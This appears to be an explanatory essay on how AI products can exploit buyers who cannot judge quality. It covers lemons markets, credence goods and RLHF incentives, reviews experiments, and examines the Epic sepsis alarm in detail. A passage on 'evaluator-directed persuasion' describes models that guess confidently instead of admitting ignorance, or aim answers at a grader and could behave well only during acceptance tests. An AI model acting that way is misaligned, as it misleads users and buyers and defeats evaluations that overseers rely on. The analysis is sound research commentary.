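# How AI products can exploit buyers who cannot judge their quality

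## Why buyers who cannot judge quality are sold worse products

Under information asymmetry, the seller knows a product's quality and the buyer does not. Economists have long studied this in markets such as used cars and insurance, and it is also present in many purchases of artificial intelligence (AI). A hospital, law firm or government office choosing an AI system usually sees a demonstration, a score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) and an accuracy figure from the vendor, but it seldom has the staff or data to find out how often the system goes wrong. The demonstration, score and accuracy figure are proxies, or measurable substitutes for quality, and a seller can improve them without improving the quality itself. Training can do the same, because developers train models partly on the approval of people who may miss errors.

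Leading language models differ widely in how often they guess when they do not know an answer, a difference that a buyer who cannot judge quality would miss. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, asks each model factual questions and measures its hallucination rate. Of the questions a model does not answer correctly, this is the share it answers wrongly instead of admitting that it does not know. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the rate at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put it at 59% for OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

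In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Argon and GPT-6 Astra the same 53 points on the firm's Intelligence Index, a weighted average of many tests. Astra answered 63% of the factual questions correctly and guessed wrong on 51% of the others, while Argon answered 50% correctly and guessed wrong on 15% of the others. These figures come from an earlier version of the test and are not directly comparable with the later ones. Out of 1,000 questions, Astra would give about 630 right answers and 189 wrong ones, and Argon about 500 right and 75 wrong. Roughly 23% of Astra's answers would be wrong, against 13% of Argon's. A buyer who can check each answer may well prefer Astra because it answers more questions correctly, but a buyer who cannot check would get 114 more wrong answers from Astra than from Argon and be unable to tell them from the right ones.

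A demonstration would not reveal this difference, because the vendor picks the questions and the two models look alike on questions both can answer. The overall ranking is only slightly more helpful. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on this test makes up 10% of the index and not guessing makes up 5%, so the difference between a guessing rate of 4% and one of 59% is worth less than three index points. That can still move a model a place or two, because the leading models have similar scores. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second and Neon third with 61 points, one point ahead of Carbon. But a buyer who reads only the ranking cannot tell whether a model's place reflects its knowledge, its coding ability or how often it declines to answer when unsure.

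Vendors' own figures can also be hard for buyers to interpret. Fortune (2026) found from archived copies of OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra that the model's reported hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% in about three hours that day. OpenAI described its changes as fixes, meant to give the best estimate of how the available model performs. Rates of 2% and 50% can both be correct for the same model, since tests differ in how hard the questions are and in what they count. A buyer who sees only one of these rates has no way of knowing that the other could also be correct.

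None of these figures is evidence that a company gave up reliability to sell more. Economics can help explain why a company might do that.

### The market for lemons

"Lemon" is American slang for a bad car and, more generally, for a low-quality product that looks like a good one when it is sold. In *The Market for "Lemons"*, the economist George Akerlof (1970) explained how buyers' inability to spot lemons can drive good products off the market. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), which awarded Akerlof a share of that year's economics prize, called the article probably the most important single work in the economics of information.

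To illustrate the mechanism with simple numbers (not Akerlof's), suppose that half the sellers of an AI tool have a good product, worth 100 to a buyer and 80 to its seller. The other half have a bad product, or lemon, worth 40 to a buyer and 20 to its seller.

- If buyers could tell the two apart, both would sell, the good one at a price between 80 and 100 and the lemon at a price between 20 and 40.
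- Buyers cannot tell, so they offer no more than the average value, which is 70.
- For the sellers of good products 70 is less than 80, and they leave.
- Buyers realise that only lemons remain and cut their offer to 40.

The good products stay unsold even if everyone is honest and sensible, and even though each one is worth 20 more to a buyer than to its owner. But if more than two thirds of the products were good, the average value would exceed 80, and the sellers of good products would stay in the market. Lemons would then sell at the same price as good products, and their buyers would bear the loss.

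In Akerlof's own model, quality varies continuously and the outcome is worse. Quality, x, is spread evenly from 0 to 2. A car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, so every car should change hands. But at a price p, owners offer only the cars worth p or less to them, and the average quality of those cars is p/2. Buyers value that average at 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, which is always less than the price, so no car sells.

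Akerlof's article also points out that when buyers judge goods by a statistic for the whole class, the reward for one seller's better quality goes mostly to the class, so each seller has a reason to let quality slip. A vendor that makes a medical AI product carefully gains little from its care if hospitals judge all medical AI together. Akerlof also showed that if buyers and sellers have the same estimates of quality, trade continues at a price that reflects the expected quality. An AI vendor, like the hospital buying its system, may not know how well the system will work on that hospital's patients. This shared ignorance leaves some buyers disappointed, but it does not push good sellers out. That happens only if sellers know more than buyers, for instance from internal tests that they do not publish.

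In Akerlof's model, owners have a car of fixed quality and decide only whether to sell it. The model leaves out the important decision for a software company, which is how reliable to make its product. The company pays for much of that reliability before the first sale, and may then keep selling at 70 rather than leave the market. Researchers have since run a simulated market in AI systems to see how people fare when some of the products are lemons. Akerlof named guarantees, brand names and licensing as institutions that counteract the problem, and AI buyers can use some of them too.

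### When the buyer finds out

Economists sort goods by when, if ever, a buyer can judge their quality. In 1970, Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, whose quality a buyer can inspect before paying, from experience goods, whose quality shows only in use. A car is an experience good because its owner learns its quality by driving it. In 1973, Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them. One of their examples was the removal of an appendix. The patient feels the same afterwards whether the organ was diseased or healthy, so never learns whether the operation was necessary.

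Some AI products are close to search goods. Anyone can look at a few dozen pictures from an image generator, or listen to a synthetic voice, and decide whether the quality is good enough. Dictation software is an experience good for people who dictate their own words, because they know what they said and will notice within a week how often the text is wrong.

Many of the more expensive uses of AI are at least partly credence goods. If an alarm warns that a patient is about to fall ill, and staff treat the patient, who then stays well, nobody on the ward can tell whether the treatment worked or the alarm was false. Someone who acts on a chatbot's wrong answer about the law may not discover the mistake for years. A coding assistant belongs in two classes, because its user sees immediately whether the program runs, but a security hole in the program can go unnoticed until somebody exploits it.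 The guessing rates described above can also go unnoticed. A person who only asks questions they do not know the answers to, and never looks anything up, could use a model with a 59% guessing rate for a year and think it excellent.

Which class a product belongs to also depends on who is buying it. A radiologist is far better able than the hospital's purchasing office to judge a system that reads X-rays. The usual consumer protections, such as free trials, customer reviews and the threat of switching to a competitor, depend on buyers finding out how good the product is. They work for dictation software, but for a credence good, a customer's satisfaction is weak evidence of quality, because bad products also leave customers satisfied.

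### Paying for judgement

In *What Money Cannot Buy*, a February 2020 essay listed on the *Expertise* page of the online forum LessWrong, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that even a large budget does not buy expertise the buyer cannot recognise. A generous offer attracts both real experts and pretenders. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will choose by appearance, and the pretenders may well look better. Hiring a consultant to make the choice does not solve the problem, because the buyer then has to choose the consultant.

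Wentworth's later essay, *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth*, applies the same point to presidents and billionaires. Some people probably know which presidential orders would make an economy grow, but a president cannot pick them out from the millions who claim to know. Some of these claimants are sincere, which matters in procurement because a vendor who believes in a bad product makes a more convincing case for it than one who knows it is bad.

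The argument is strongest when the result is as hard to judge as the expert. Someone who knows nothing about locks cannot tell whether a locksmith is good by listening to them, but can see whether the door opens. People can also pay for tests that measure a hidden quality, as Artificial Analysis has done for guessing by AI models. But buyers still need expertise to know that this measure matters more than the many others available.

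### Polish and reliability

A seller deciding what to build may face buyers whose judgement stays poor. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed the general form of this problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, an employer pays a worker who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure well. Strong rewards for the measured tasks draw effort away from the others, so the employer may do better to pay a flat wage. For example, teachers whose pay depends on test scores have reason to neglect whatever the test leaves out.

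An invented example shows how large the effect can be. A seller has 10 units of effort to divide between visible polish, v, and hidden reliability, h. The evaluator (whoever judges the product: a buyer, a reviewer, a paid rater, a user or another model) mostly notices polish, and the buyer mostly needs reliability:

- evaluator's score = 0.8√v + 0.2√h
- buyer's true value = 0.2√v + 0.8√h

Because of the square roots, each extra unit of effort on polish or reliability adds less than the one before. A seller who wants the highest score moves effort towards polish until a little more effort on either would raise the score equally, which happens when 0.8/√v = 0.2/√h. This makes v sixteen times h, so out of 10 units of effort, about 9.4 go into polish and 0.6 into reliability. The buyer gets a value of 1.23, about 47% of the 2.61 that the same effort could have provided with the opposite split.

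Other evaluators would produce other products from the same seller:

| Weight of polish in the score | Effort on polish | Effort on reliability | Buyer's share of attainable value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 9.4 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 86% |
| 0.8 | 9.4 | 0.6 | 47% |
| 1.0 | 10.0 | 0 | 24% |

An imperfect evaluator can still help a lot. One who weighs polish and reliability equally recovers most of the loss, even though those weights are far from the buyer's real needs. The example also shows why steady improvement is poor evidence that buyers are well served. If the seller doubles its effort to 20 units, the buyer's value rises by about 41% and customers will truthfully report that the product has improved, but the buyer still receives 47% of the possible value.

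The weights are made up, and the model assumes that polish and reliability compete for the same effort. Often they don't, because a clearly written answer is also easier to check. But overall scores and hidden qualities sometimes move in opposite directions. Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6.2 Sol gained 2 points on the Intelligence Index but lost 14 points on a test of questions about code, where it was more likely than its predecessor to leave out key facts. Such omissions are very hard for a reader to notice.

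A scoring rule can have the same effect even without a buyer. Artificial Analysis (2025) traced part of the guessing problem to benchmarks that give a point for a correct answer and deduct nothing for a wrong one. Suppose a model has a probability p of guessing right. A guess then earns p points on average and saying "I don't know" earns none, so guessing scores better however small p is. If a wrong answer lost one point, a guess would earn 2p − 1 points on average, and guessing would score better only when the model was more likely right than wrong. A laboratory that wants to rank high on a benchmark without this penalty therefore has an incentive to train a model that never says "I don't know".

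### How approval enters training

The usual way to bring human judgement into a model's training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers have a model that already produces fluent text write two or more answers to the same request, and paid raters mark the one they prefer. Using many thousands of these choices, the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict human ratings. It gives each answer a score, and in the common version, the predicted probability that a rater prefers one answer to another grows with the difference between their scores. The first model then writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it began. The raters never see most of these answers, and the reward model has learned only from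 the choices they made. If they tended to prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one because they could not tell which was right, the reward model will tend to score the confident one higher, and training will make such answers more common.

The rater corresponds to the evaluator in the example above, and adjusting the model replaces the seller's decision about effort. The adjustment builds the raters' weights on polish and reliability into the model, whether or not anyone at the company knows what those weights are.

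### Three routes to the same harm

Evaluator-directed persuasion is behaviour, intended or not, that raises an evaluator's approval without improving the quality of what is being judged. It can reach a buyer of AI by three routes. No known experiment trains a model on the verdicts of real procurement reviews, so the evidence for each route comes from related cases, which differ in who the evaluator was.

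The most familiar reason is that the seller adapts the product and the pitch. A company chooses which examples to demonstrate, which benchmark to advertise and which definition of accuracy to put in the brochure, and it has its engineers work on the features that win contracts. This can happen with any product, and Akerlof would have recognised it. It can also happen without bad faith. If ten vendors each believe in their own way of measuring accuracy, and buyers choose the highest figure, the vendor with the most flattering method wins the contract.

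Training on approval can also shape a model in ways nobody intended. Even when developers want helpful answers and raters try to do their job well, the model still picks up habits that raters like for the wrong reasons, such as sounding confident, agreeing with the user or writing long answers. Something similar happens when a company trains several versions of a model and releases the one that test users prefer. Detecting these effects takes experiments that compare the accuracy of a model's answers before and after such training, because they can't be inferred from the company's intentions or the model's manner.

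Finally, a model may internally represent who or what will judge its answer and what that judge rewards, and fit the answer to that judge. In training, the judge is often a grader, a usually automated process that scores the model's outputs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complained that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will value, which may not be what the user meant. That is a commentator's impression of how the model behaves, and a habit left over from training could produce the same impression. A researcher can distinguish the two explanations by telling the model that a different judge with different tastes will read the answer. A habit should persist, whereas a model that aims at its judge should change its answer to suit the new one. The difference matters to buyers because a model that aims at its judge could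 behave well throughout an acceptance test and differently once the test was over.

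## A simulated market in which people choose among good and bad AI systems

Akerlof worked out what sensible buyers and sellers would do in a market with lemons. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) studied what people do when the lemons are AI systems. For their paper *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, they built a small artificial market and recruited 330 people online to use it. Participants received £2.50 plus £0.10 for each correct decision, which came to about £4.40 for 25 minutes.

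Each participant made thirty yes-or-no decisions, ten on each of three tasks: whether a photograph of skin showed cancer, whether to approve a loan application, and whether the writer of a hotel review had stayed at the hotel. For each decision, they could answer themselves or pick one of ten AI systems and accept its answer. They learned immediately whether the answer was right. Ten new systems then replaced the old ones, so nobody could find a good system and stick with it, but the proportion of bad systems stayed the same. The systems were simulated and gave right answers at preset rates.

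### What made a system a lemon

Every system had a simulated benchmark accuracy score and a data quality level, which represented how well its training data had prepared it for cases outside the benchmark. Good systems were high on both and gave the right answer 90% of the time. Lemons all had poor data and were right 15% of the time. Two thirds of the lemons also had a low accuracy score, around 65%, but the other third scored around 90%, like the good systems.

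A success rate of 15% is much worse than tossing a coin. Few real products are that bad, and a buyer would probably take longer to notice a bad product that failed less often.

The researchers put three, six or nine lemons among the ten systems. Some participants saw only the systems' names (no disclosure), while others also saw the accuracy scores (partial disclosure). That made six groups of 50 people. Another 30 people faced nine lemons and saw both accuracy and data quality (full disclosure), so they could always identify the one good system.

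### What a rational buyer would do

Erlei and colleagues compared participants with an imaginary buyer who maximises average earnings and uses Bayes' rule to update probabilities on new evidence. A correct answer earned 30 coins. The researchers assumed that people would be right 55% of the time on their own, so deciding alone was worth 16.5 coins on average. Using a good system was worth 27 coins on average, and using a lemon was worth 4.5.

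Suppose that six of the ten systems are lemons. Without scores, a system picked at random is worth 0.4 × 27 + 0.6 × 4.5 = 13.5 coins. That is 3 less than deciding alone, so the buyer should never delegate. Once the scores are visible, the buyer can ignore the four systems with low scores, which are all lemons. The six others are the four good systems and two lemons, and Bayes' rule gives:

probability that a high-scoring system is good = 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 1/3) = 2/3

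A high-scoring system is therefore worth 2/3 × 27 + 1/3 × 4.5 = 19.5 coins on average, 3 more than deciding alone. The buyer should now delegate every decision, even though a third of the chosen systems will still be lemons.

The same calculation for each version of the market gives the average gain or loss, in coins, from delegating one decision:

| Lemons among ten systems | No disclosure | Accuracy shown | Accuracy and data quality shown |
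|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +3.8 | +7.7 | not tested |
| 6 | −3.0 | +3.0 | not tested |
| 9 | −9.8 | −6.4 | +10.5 |

These figures follow from the paper's stated parameters. The paper's figures for three and nine lemons are up to 1.5 coins higher, but the best decision is the same in every case.

The accuracy score is useful only because most lemons cannot get a high one. When six in ten systems are lemons, a buyer should go back to deciding alone if more than about 58% of the lemons score high. In the experiment, this proportion was fixed at one third, and participants were told so. In a real market, sellers can raise it by tuning their products to the benchmark, and buyers have no easy way to find out how many have done so.

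### What people did

Participants delegated about 60% of decisions when three systems in ten were lemons, 48% when six were and 33% when nine were, counting people with and without accuracy scores together. They adjusted in the right direction but far too little. Most people would have earned more by delegating everything when there were three lemons and nothing when there were nine. With nine lemons, a system picked at random was right 22.5% of the time and even a high-scoring one only 34%, so someone who knew nothing about skin cancer or loans would have done better by tossing a coin.

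Participants also learned little, despite seeing the result of every decision. Twice during each task, the researchers asked them how many of the ten systems were lemons. Without disclosure, people guessed too high when lemons were rare and too low when they were common, and their guesses did not significantly improve. These beliefs probably affect behaviour. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) found, in a separate set of simulated tasks, that people who believed more strongly in an AI's accuracy were much more likely to hand it a decision.

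Accuracy scores helped people choose better systems but had no detectable effect on how often they delegated, even with six lemons, when a buyer should never delegate without the scores and always delegate with them. By avoiding lemons, participants who saw the scores got about 1.2 more decisions right out of ten when there were three lemons, and 0.8 more when there were six.

In Erlei and colleagues' regression, this improvement made up roughly two thirds of the loss from doubling the lemons, slightly less than the full offset they describe. Without scores, participants earned about 39 coins less per ten decisions with six lemons than with three. With scores and six lemons, they earned about 14 coins less than people who had three lemons and no scores.

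With nine lemons, the scores made no clear difference to earnings. The paper suggests that people may use scores less well when more of them are ambiguous, and reports that participants chose lemons at a rate 55 percentage points above the best possible. That figure cannot be right. Three of the four high-scoring systems were lemons, so even someone who used the scores perfectly would have chosen a lemon 75% of the time, and 55 points more would exceed 100%. The large share of lemons among the high-scoring systems explains much of why the scores didn't help.

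The full-disclosure group could always see which system was 90% accurate, but they delegated only 58% of their decisions. They lost an average of 147 of the 810 coins they could have expected, which implies that they were right on only about half of the decisions they made themselves. The researchers suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI as possible reasons, but did not measure any of them. The group was also small, but the result is a reason not to assume that buyers with better information will act on it.

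### How well this fits Akerlof

The experiment simulates only the buyers in Akerlof's market. The "price" of using an AI system was the money a participant could have earned by deciding alone, and it did not respond to demand. There were no sellers who could leave the market, cut corners or polish their products. The study can therefore show how buyers err, but not whether their errors drive out good products.

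In the simple version of Akerlof's model, buyers protect themselves by offering less as quality falls. These participants withdrew only partly, and kept using a market in which nine in ten products were lemons. If real buyers do the same, sellers of lemons can keep making money for longer than the theory predicts.

The opposite mistake, overestimating the share of lemons, could hurt good sellers. In the earlier example of an AI tool, a good product was worth 100 to a buyer and 80 to its seller, and a lemon was worth 40 to a buyer. If buyers know that seven products in ten are good, they will offer the average value of 82, and good sellers will stay. But if they wrongly believe that only half are good, they will offer 70, and good sellers will leave. Participants who faced three lemons in ten made this kind of mistake, although they could not drive sellers out in the experiment.

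Buyers may also misjudge what AI is worth when they set the price themselves. In *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice* (Hanaki, Mao and colleagues, 2026), people bid for stock price forecasts from algorithms, financial experts and other participants. They offered the most for the algorithms' forecasts, which were no better than the others, and paid more than the advice was worth to them.

A participant deciding, for ten pence, whether a hotel review is fake is in a very different position from a hospital signing a contract. The hospital can run a trial or ask other hospitals about the product. But it also has to deal with salespeople, whom the experiment left out, and it may never get the immediate, reliable feedback that every participant received.

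### When nobody reveals the right answer

That feedback made the simulated AI systems experience goods. In *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2022), some participants never learned the right answer. The 1,263 participants each estimated the number of dots in sixteen images, which contained between 942 and 3,084 dots. They had 60 seconds to look at each image and could earn a bonus for accuracy. After each first guess, they saw an algorithm's estimate and could revise their own.

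The algorithm always underestimated the number of dots because it scaled up from counts of three small areas near the edge of the image, where the dots were sparser than in the middle. In the first round, its estimate was a little over a third of the true number. On average, people who got no explanation or feedback still moved their guesses towards the algorithm's estimate in every round. Even those whose first guess lay between the estimate and the truth moved towards the estimate, and so away from the right answer. The researchers concluded that people treated the advice as a credence good, and that an organisation cannot rely on its staff's opinion to judge how good an algorithm is.

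People had some reason to follow the algorithm. Their average first guess was even lower than the algorithm's, so many gained by moving towards it, and without the right answers they could hardly tell whether they had gained. In a revised version, *Advised by an Algorithm*, Biermann, Horton and Walter (2025) moved the credence-good argument to an appendix and cautioned that it depends heavily on the task.

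The researchers also tested two ways of helping people judge the algorithm. Some participants saw which areas it sampled and read how it worked, some learned the true number of dots after each round, and some got both. The typical size of the error in their revised guesses was as follows:

| Help given | Typical error in the revised guess |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5 times too high or too low |
| Explanation | 3.5 times |
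| True answer after each round | 1.6 times |
| Both | 2.2 times |

The explanation made people trust the algorithm less, but people who know that an estimate is biased still may not know the right number. Some of the harm came from people who entered implausibly low guesses, perhaps because the explanation confused or annoyed them. The harm is smaller when those guesses are excluded, and the revised paper claims only that explanation did not improve performance.

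Learning the true answer clearly helped, but perhaps by improving people's own guesses rather than their judgment of the algorithm. Someone who knows that the last image had 1,500 dots, and sees that the new one looks twice as full, can make a good guess without any algorithm.

The revised paper added 302 participants who received both kinds of help while the algorithm's quality varied. In every other round the dots were spread evenly, which made the algorithm's estimates accurate. Participants followed it more closely when it was accurate, so people can learn when to trust a system if they know how it works and see how it performs. Many buyers of AI have neither kind of information, and a vendor's explanation of its method is a poor substitute for records of how often the product was right.

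### Why a seller might not build the reliable product

Sellers can exploit anything buyers don't check, including how much they receive. Companies often charge for language models by the token, a small piece of text, and customers cannot easily verify the count. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) argues that this gives providers a significant incentive to overcharge, and cites the growing number of small providers with little reputation to lose.

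Reliability is even harder to check. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) models two companies that each choose whether to make a reliable or an unreliable AI product. The reliable product makes fewer errors, but it is slower, costs more to run and requires an upfront investment. Its maker can buy a certificate of quality, which is always truthful. Only some buyers understand certificates, and the others choose by price, speed and personal preference.

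Let v be the value of the extra reliability to a user, d the cost to the user of the delay, c the extra running cost per user, and s the share of buyers who recognise the reliability. Against an unreliable rival, a company can profit from building the reliable product only if

s × v > d + c

and even then the extra profit has to cover the investment and any spending on certificates.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that reliability is worth 20 to each user, the delay reduces the product's value to them by 2, and running the better product costs an extra 4. Each user would be better off by 14 after subtracting the delay and the running cost. But if only one buyer in five can recognise the reliability, s × v is 4, which is less than the 6 needed to cover them. Neither company would build the reliable product, even if it required no up-front investment. At least 30% of buyers would have to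 recognise reliability before the product could be profitable.

Zhang and colleagues call this a quality trap. Both companies sell the unreliable product, although users and companies combined would gain if one company switched to the better one. The trap can arise without dishonesty or a hidden stock of bad products, since both companies could build the better product.

The model is theoretical and contains no data on how many buyers understand certificates or what reliability costs. It also makes strong assumptions. Only two companies compete, and only once, so neither can build a reputation. Buyers who do not understand certificates give reliability no weight when they choose, and do not become suspicious of a company that has no certificate. Such suspicion would make the trap smaller, while false or misleading certificates would make it larger. The trap is not universal. In Artificial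 Analysis' October 2026 results, Google's Gemini 4 Argon guessed far less often than Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

The experiment with accuracy scores gives some reason for optimism about s, since ordinary people made good use of a simple score when they knew how far to trust it. Certificates that only specialists can read would help much less. In the model, certification works only through the buyers who understand it, whereas a minimum standard keeps unreliable products off the market whether or not buyers can recognise them. However, a standard would also ban fast, cheap tools from uses where mistakes hardly matter.

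Making companies pay for the harm their errors cause also works in the model, even if no buyer understands a certificate, because it makes the unreliable product more expensive to sell. But someone must first discover the error and trace it to the product, which is hard with a credence good.

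## The Epic sepsis alarm, tested after hospitals had bought it

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs are vague and doctors often miss them. Epic Systems, which supplies many American hospitals with patient-record software, offered an alarm called the Epic Sepsis Model. It uses a patient's record to calculate a risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes, and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen.

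The original model was a form of logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and turns the total into a score. Epic built it from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it after its release in 2017 or 2018 (accounts differ). STAT's health newsletter *Breaking News* (2022) pointed out that the alarm was first released without government review or third-party testing, while a drug with similar life-saving claims would have needed government review.

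A hospital considering the alarm could read Epic's confidential information sheet, ask other hospitals what they thought of the alarm, and see how popular it was. Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. Transparency*, a university teaching case, says that Epic widely advertised the adoption rate but released no peer-reviewed studies of accuracy. Adoption is poor evidence of quality if each hospital is relying on the others to have checked.

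A hospital could not find out from any of this how often the alarm would be right on its own wards. It had the patient records needed for a test, but it also needed analysts who could work out which past patients had sepsis and when it began. Many hospitals switch on such tools without testing them this way.

### One alert in eight

Epic's documentation summarised the model's accuracy as an area under the curve, or AUC. The curve plots the share of sepsis cases the alarm would catch against the share of other patients it would wrongly flag, at every possible threshold. The area under it is the probability that the model gave a random patient who developed sepsis a higher score than a random patient who did not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026)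 reports Epic's own range for the original model as 0.76 to 0.83.

In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of Epic's sepsis alarm in JAMA Internal Medicine. They examined 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a stay as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or if the patient had a sepsis diagnosis code plus two signs of inflammation and one of organ failure within six hours. The alarm's AUC was 0.63.

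The researchers also counted alerts at a threshold of 6, which is within the range Epic recommended. The alarm missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis and went off in 18% of all stays, as NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute, noted in its summary. The rest of the table follows from the study's totals:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
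| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Only 843 of the 6,971 stays with an alert (12%) involved sepsis. The alarm went off in 33% of stays with sepsis and 17% of stays without it, but stays without sepsis were fourteen times as common, so false alarms outnumbered correct ones by seven to one.

The chance of sepsis was 12% with an alert and 5% without one, but many of the correct alerts concerned patients whom doctors were already treating. There were only 183 stays in which the alarm identified a patient with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. That was one in every 38 stays with an alert, and staff had no way of knowing which one. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* reports that the model sent so many alerts that doctors ignored them or hospitals turned them off.

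Michigan's result was not unusual. Patel and colleagues combined eleven results from three studies and got an average AUC of 0.65. The individual results ran from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's range. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. An honest report from one hospital could therefore mislead another, as could the vendor's figure.

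### An alarm that echoes the doctor

A patient's record shows what doctors suspect as well as how ill the patient is. A doctor who suspects sepsis will usually order a blood culture to look for bacteria, a test for lactate (a sign that the body is short of oxygen), antibiotics or fluids. The original model's inputs included antibiotic orders. If the score rises because a doctor has ordered antibiotics, the alarm reflects what the doctor already suspects.

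How much of the model's accuracy came from such clues was the question for Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They used 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, a doctor had ordered one of these tests or treatments before the patient met the formal definition. The researchers measured the model's accuracy three times, each time ignoring scores after an earlier point in the stay:

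| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before that and before any of these orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The first row makes the alarm look best, but it is the least useful because it includes scores from after sepsis had begun. In the last row, 5% of alerts were right, and about 5% of all stays involved sepsis, so the hospital would have done as well by choosing patients at random.

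A simple rule shows how easily an echo can look like a prediction. Suppose that an alarm goes off whenever a doctor orders a blood culture. Doctors did so in 72% of the stays with sepsis. Suppose also that they did so in 10% of the others (an invented figure). For a yes-or-no rule like this one, the AUC is the average of the share of sepsis cases it flags and the share of other patients it leaves alone:

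AUC = (0.72 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.81

This is within the range that Epic reported for its model, yet the rule would never tell doctors anything they did not know.

Losing the doctors' clues may not explain the whole drop in accuracy that Kamran and colleagues found, because the record also contains less information about the patient's condition early in a stay. To allow for this, the researchers built a basic model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders. When they excluded scores from after the first order, its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, and the AUC of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The basic model lost 0.09 even though it did not use orders, which suggests that the missing clues may account for only about 0.06 of the 0.15 that Epic's model lost. Even with the orders included, Epic's model was hardly better than the basic one.

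Timing was also a problem in two county emergency departments in Texas. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) tested the original version of the alarm there and found a median warning time of zero minutes.

### Epic's reply

Epic responded that the model was meant to find patients whom clinicians might otherwise miss, and pointed to the 183 such patients in the Michigan study, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It also said that each hospital must balance missed cases against false alarms when it sets a threshold. A lower threshold would have caught more of the sepsis cases at Michigan but also raised more false alarms. But the AUC covers all thresholds, so the choice of threshold cannot explain the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures.

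The definition of sepsis probably explains more of it. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh said that Epic "isn't wrong" in its analysis but had used a different definition. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when clinicians intervened. If nobody recognises a patient's sepsis, the patient may never get the billing code, and the model's failure to detect it then doesn't count as an error. This definition favours a model that predicts what doctors will do.

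The original model has also scored well in some independent tests. In a later study at four health systems, which used a different definition of sepsis, its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Epic's figures may therefore have been accurate for the patients and definition it chose, but a poor guide to what a hospital like Michigan's could expect.

Evidence on whether the alerts improved care is mixed. Kamran and colleagues cite a study that found patients with sepsis did not receive antibiotics any faster. A before-and-after study at another hospital found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis once alerts were in use, but staff may also have become better at spotting mild cases, which would lower the death rate even if care had not improved. Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* describes a favourable independent study by MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland,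 and Case Western Reserve University. Even an alarm that repeats one doctor's suspicion might help if it alerts a nurse or pharmacist.

This case belongs to the seller's own choices, one of the three routes by which evaluator-directed persuasion can reach a buyer. Epic chose the definition, the test patients and the measure that hospitals saw. The model only produced a number and did not persuade anyone. There is no evidence that Epic chose its definition to make the product look better, or that it neglected reliability because hospitals could not check it. Jenna Wiens, one of Kamran's co-authors, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion".

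### The redesigned model

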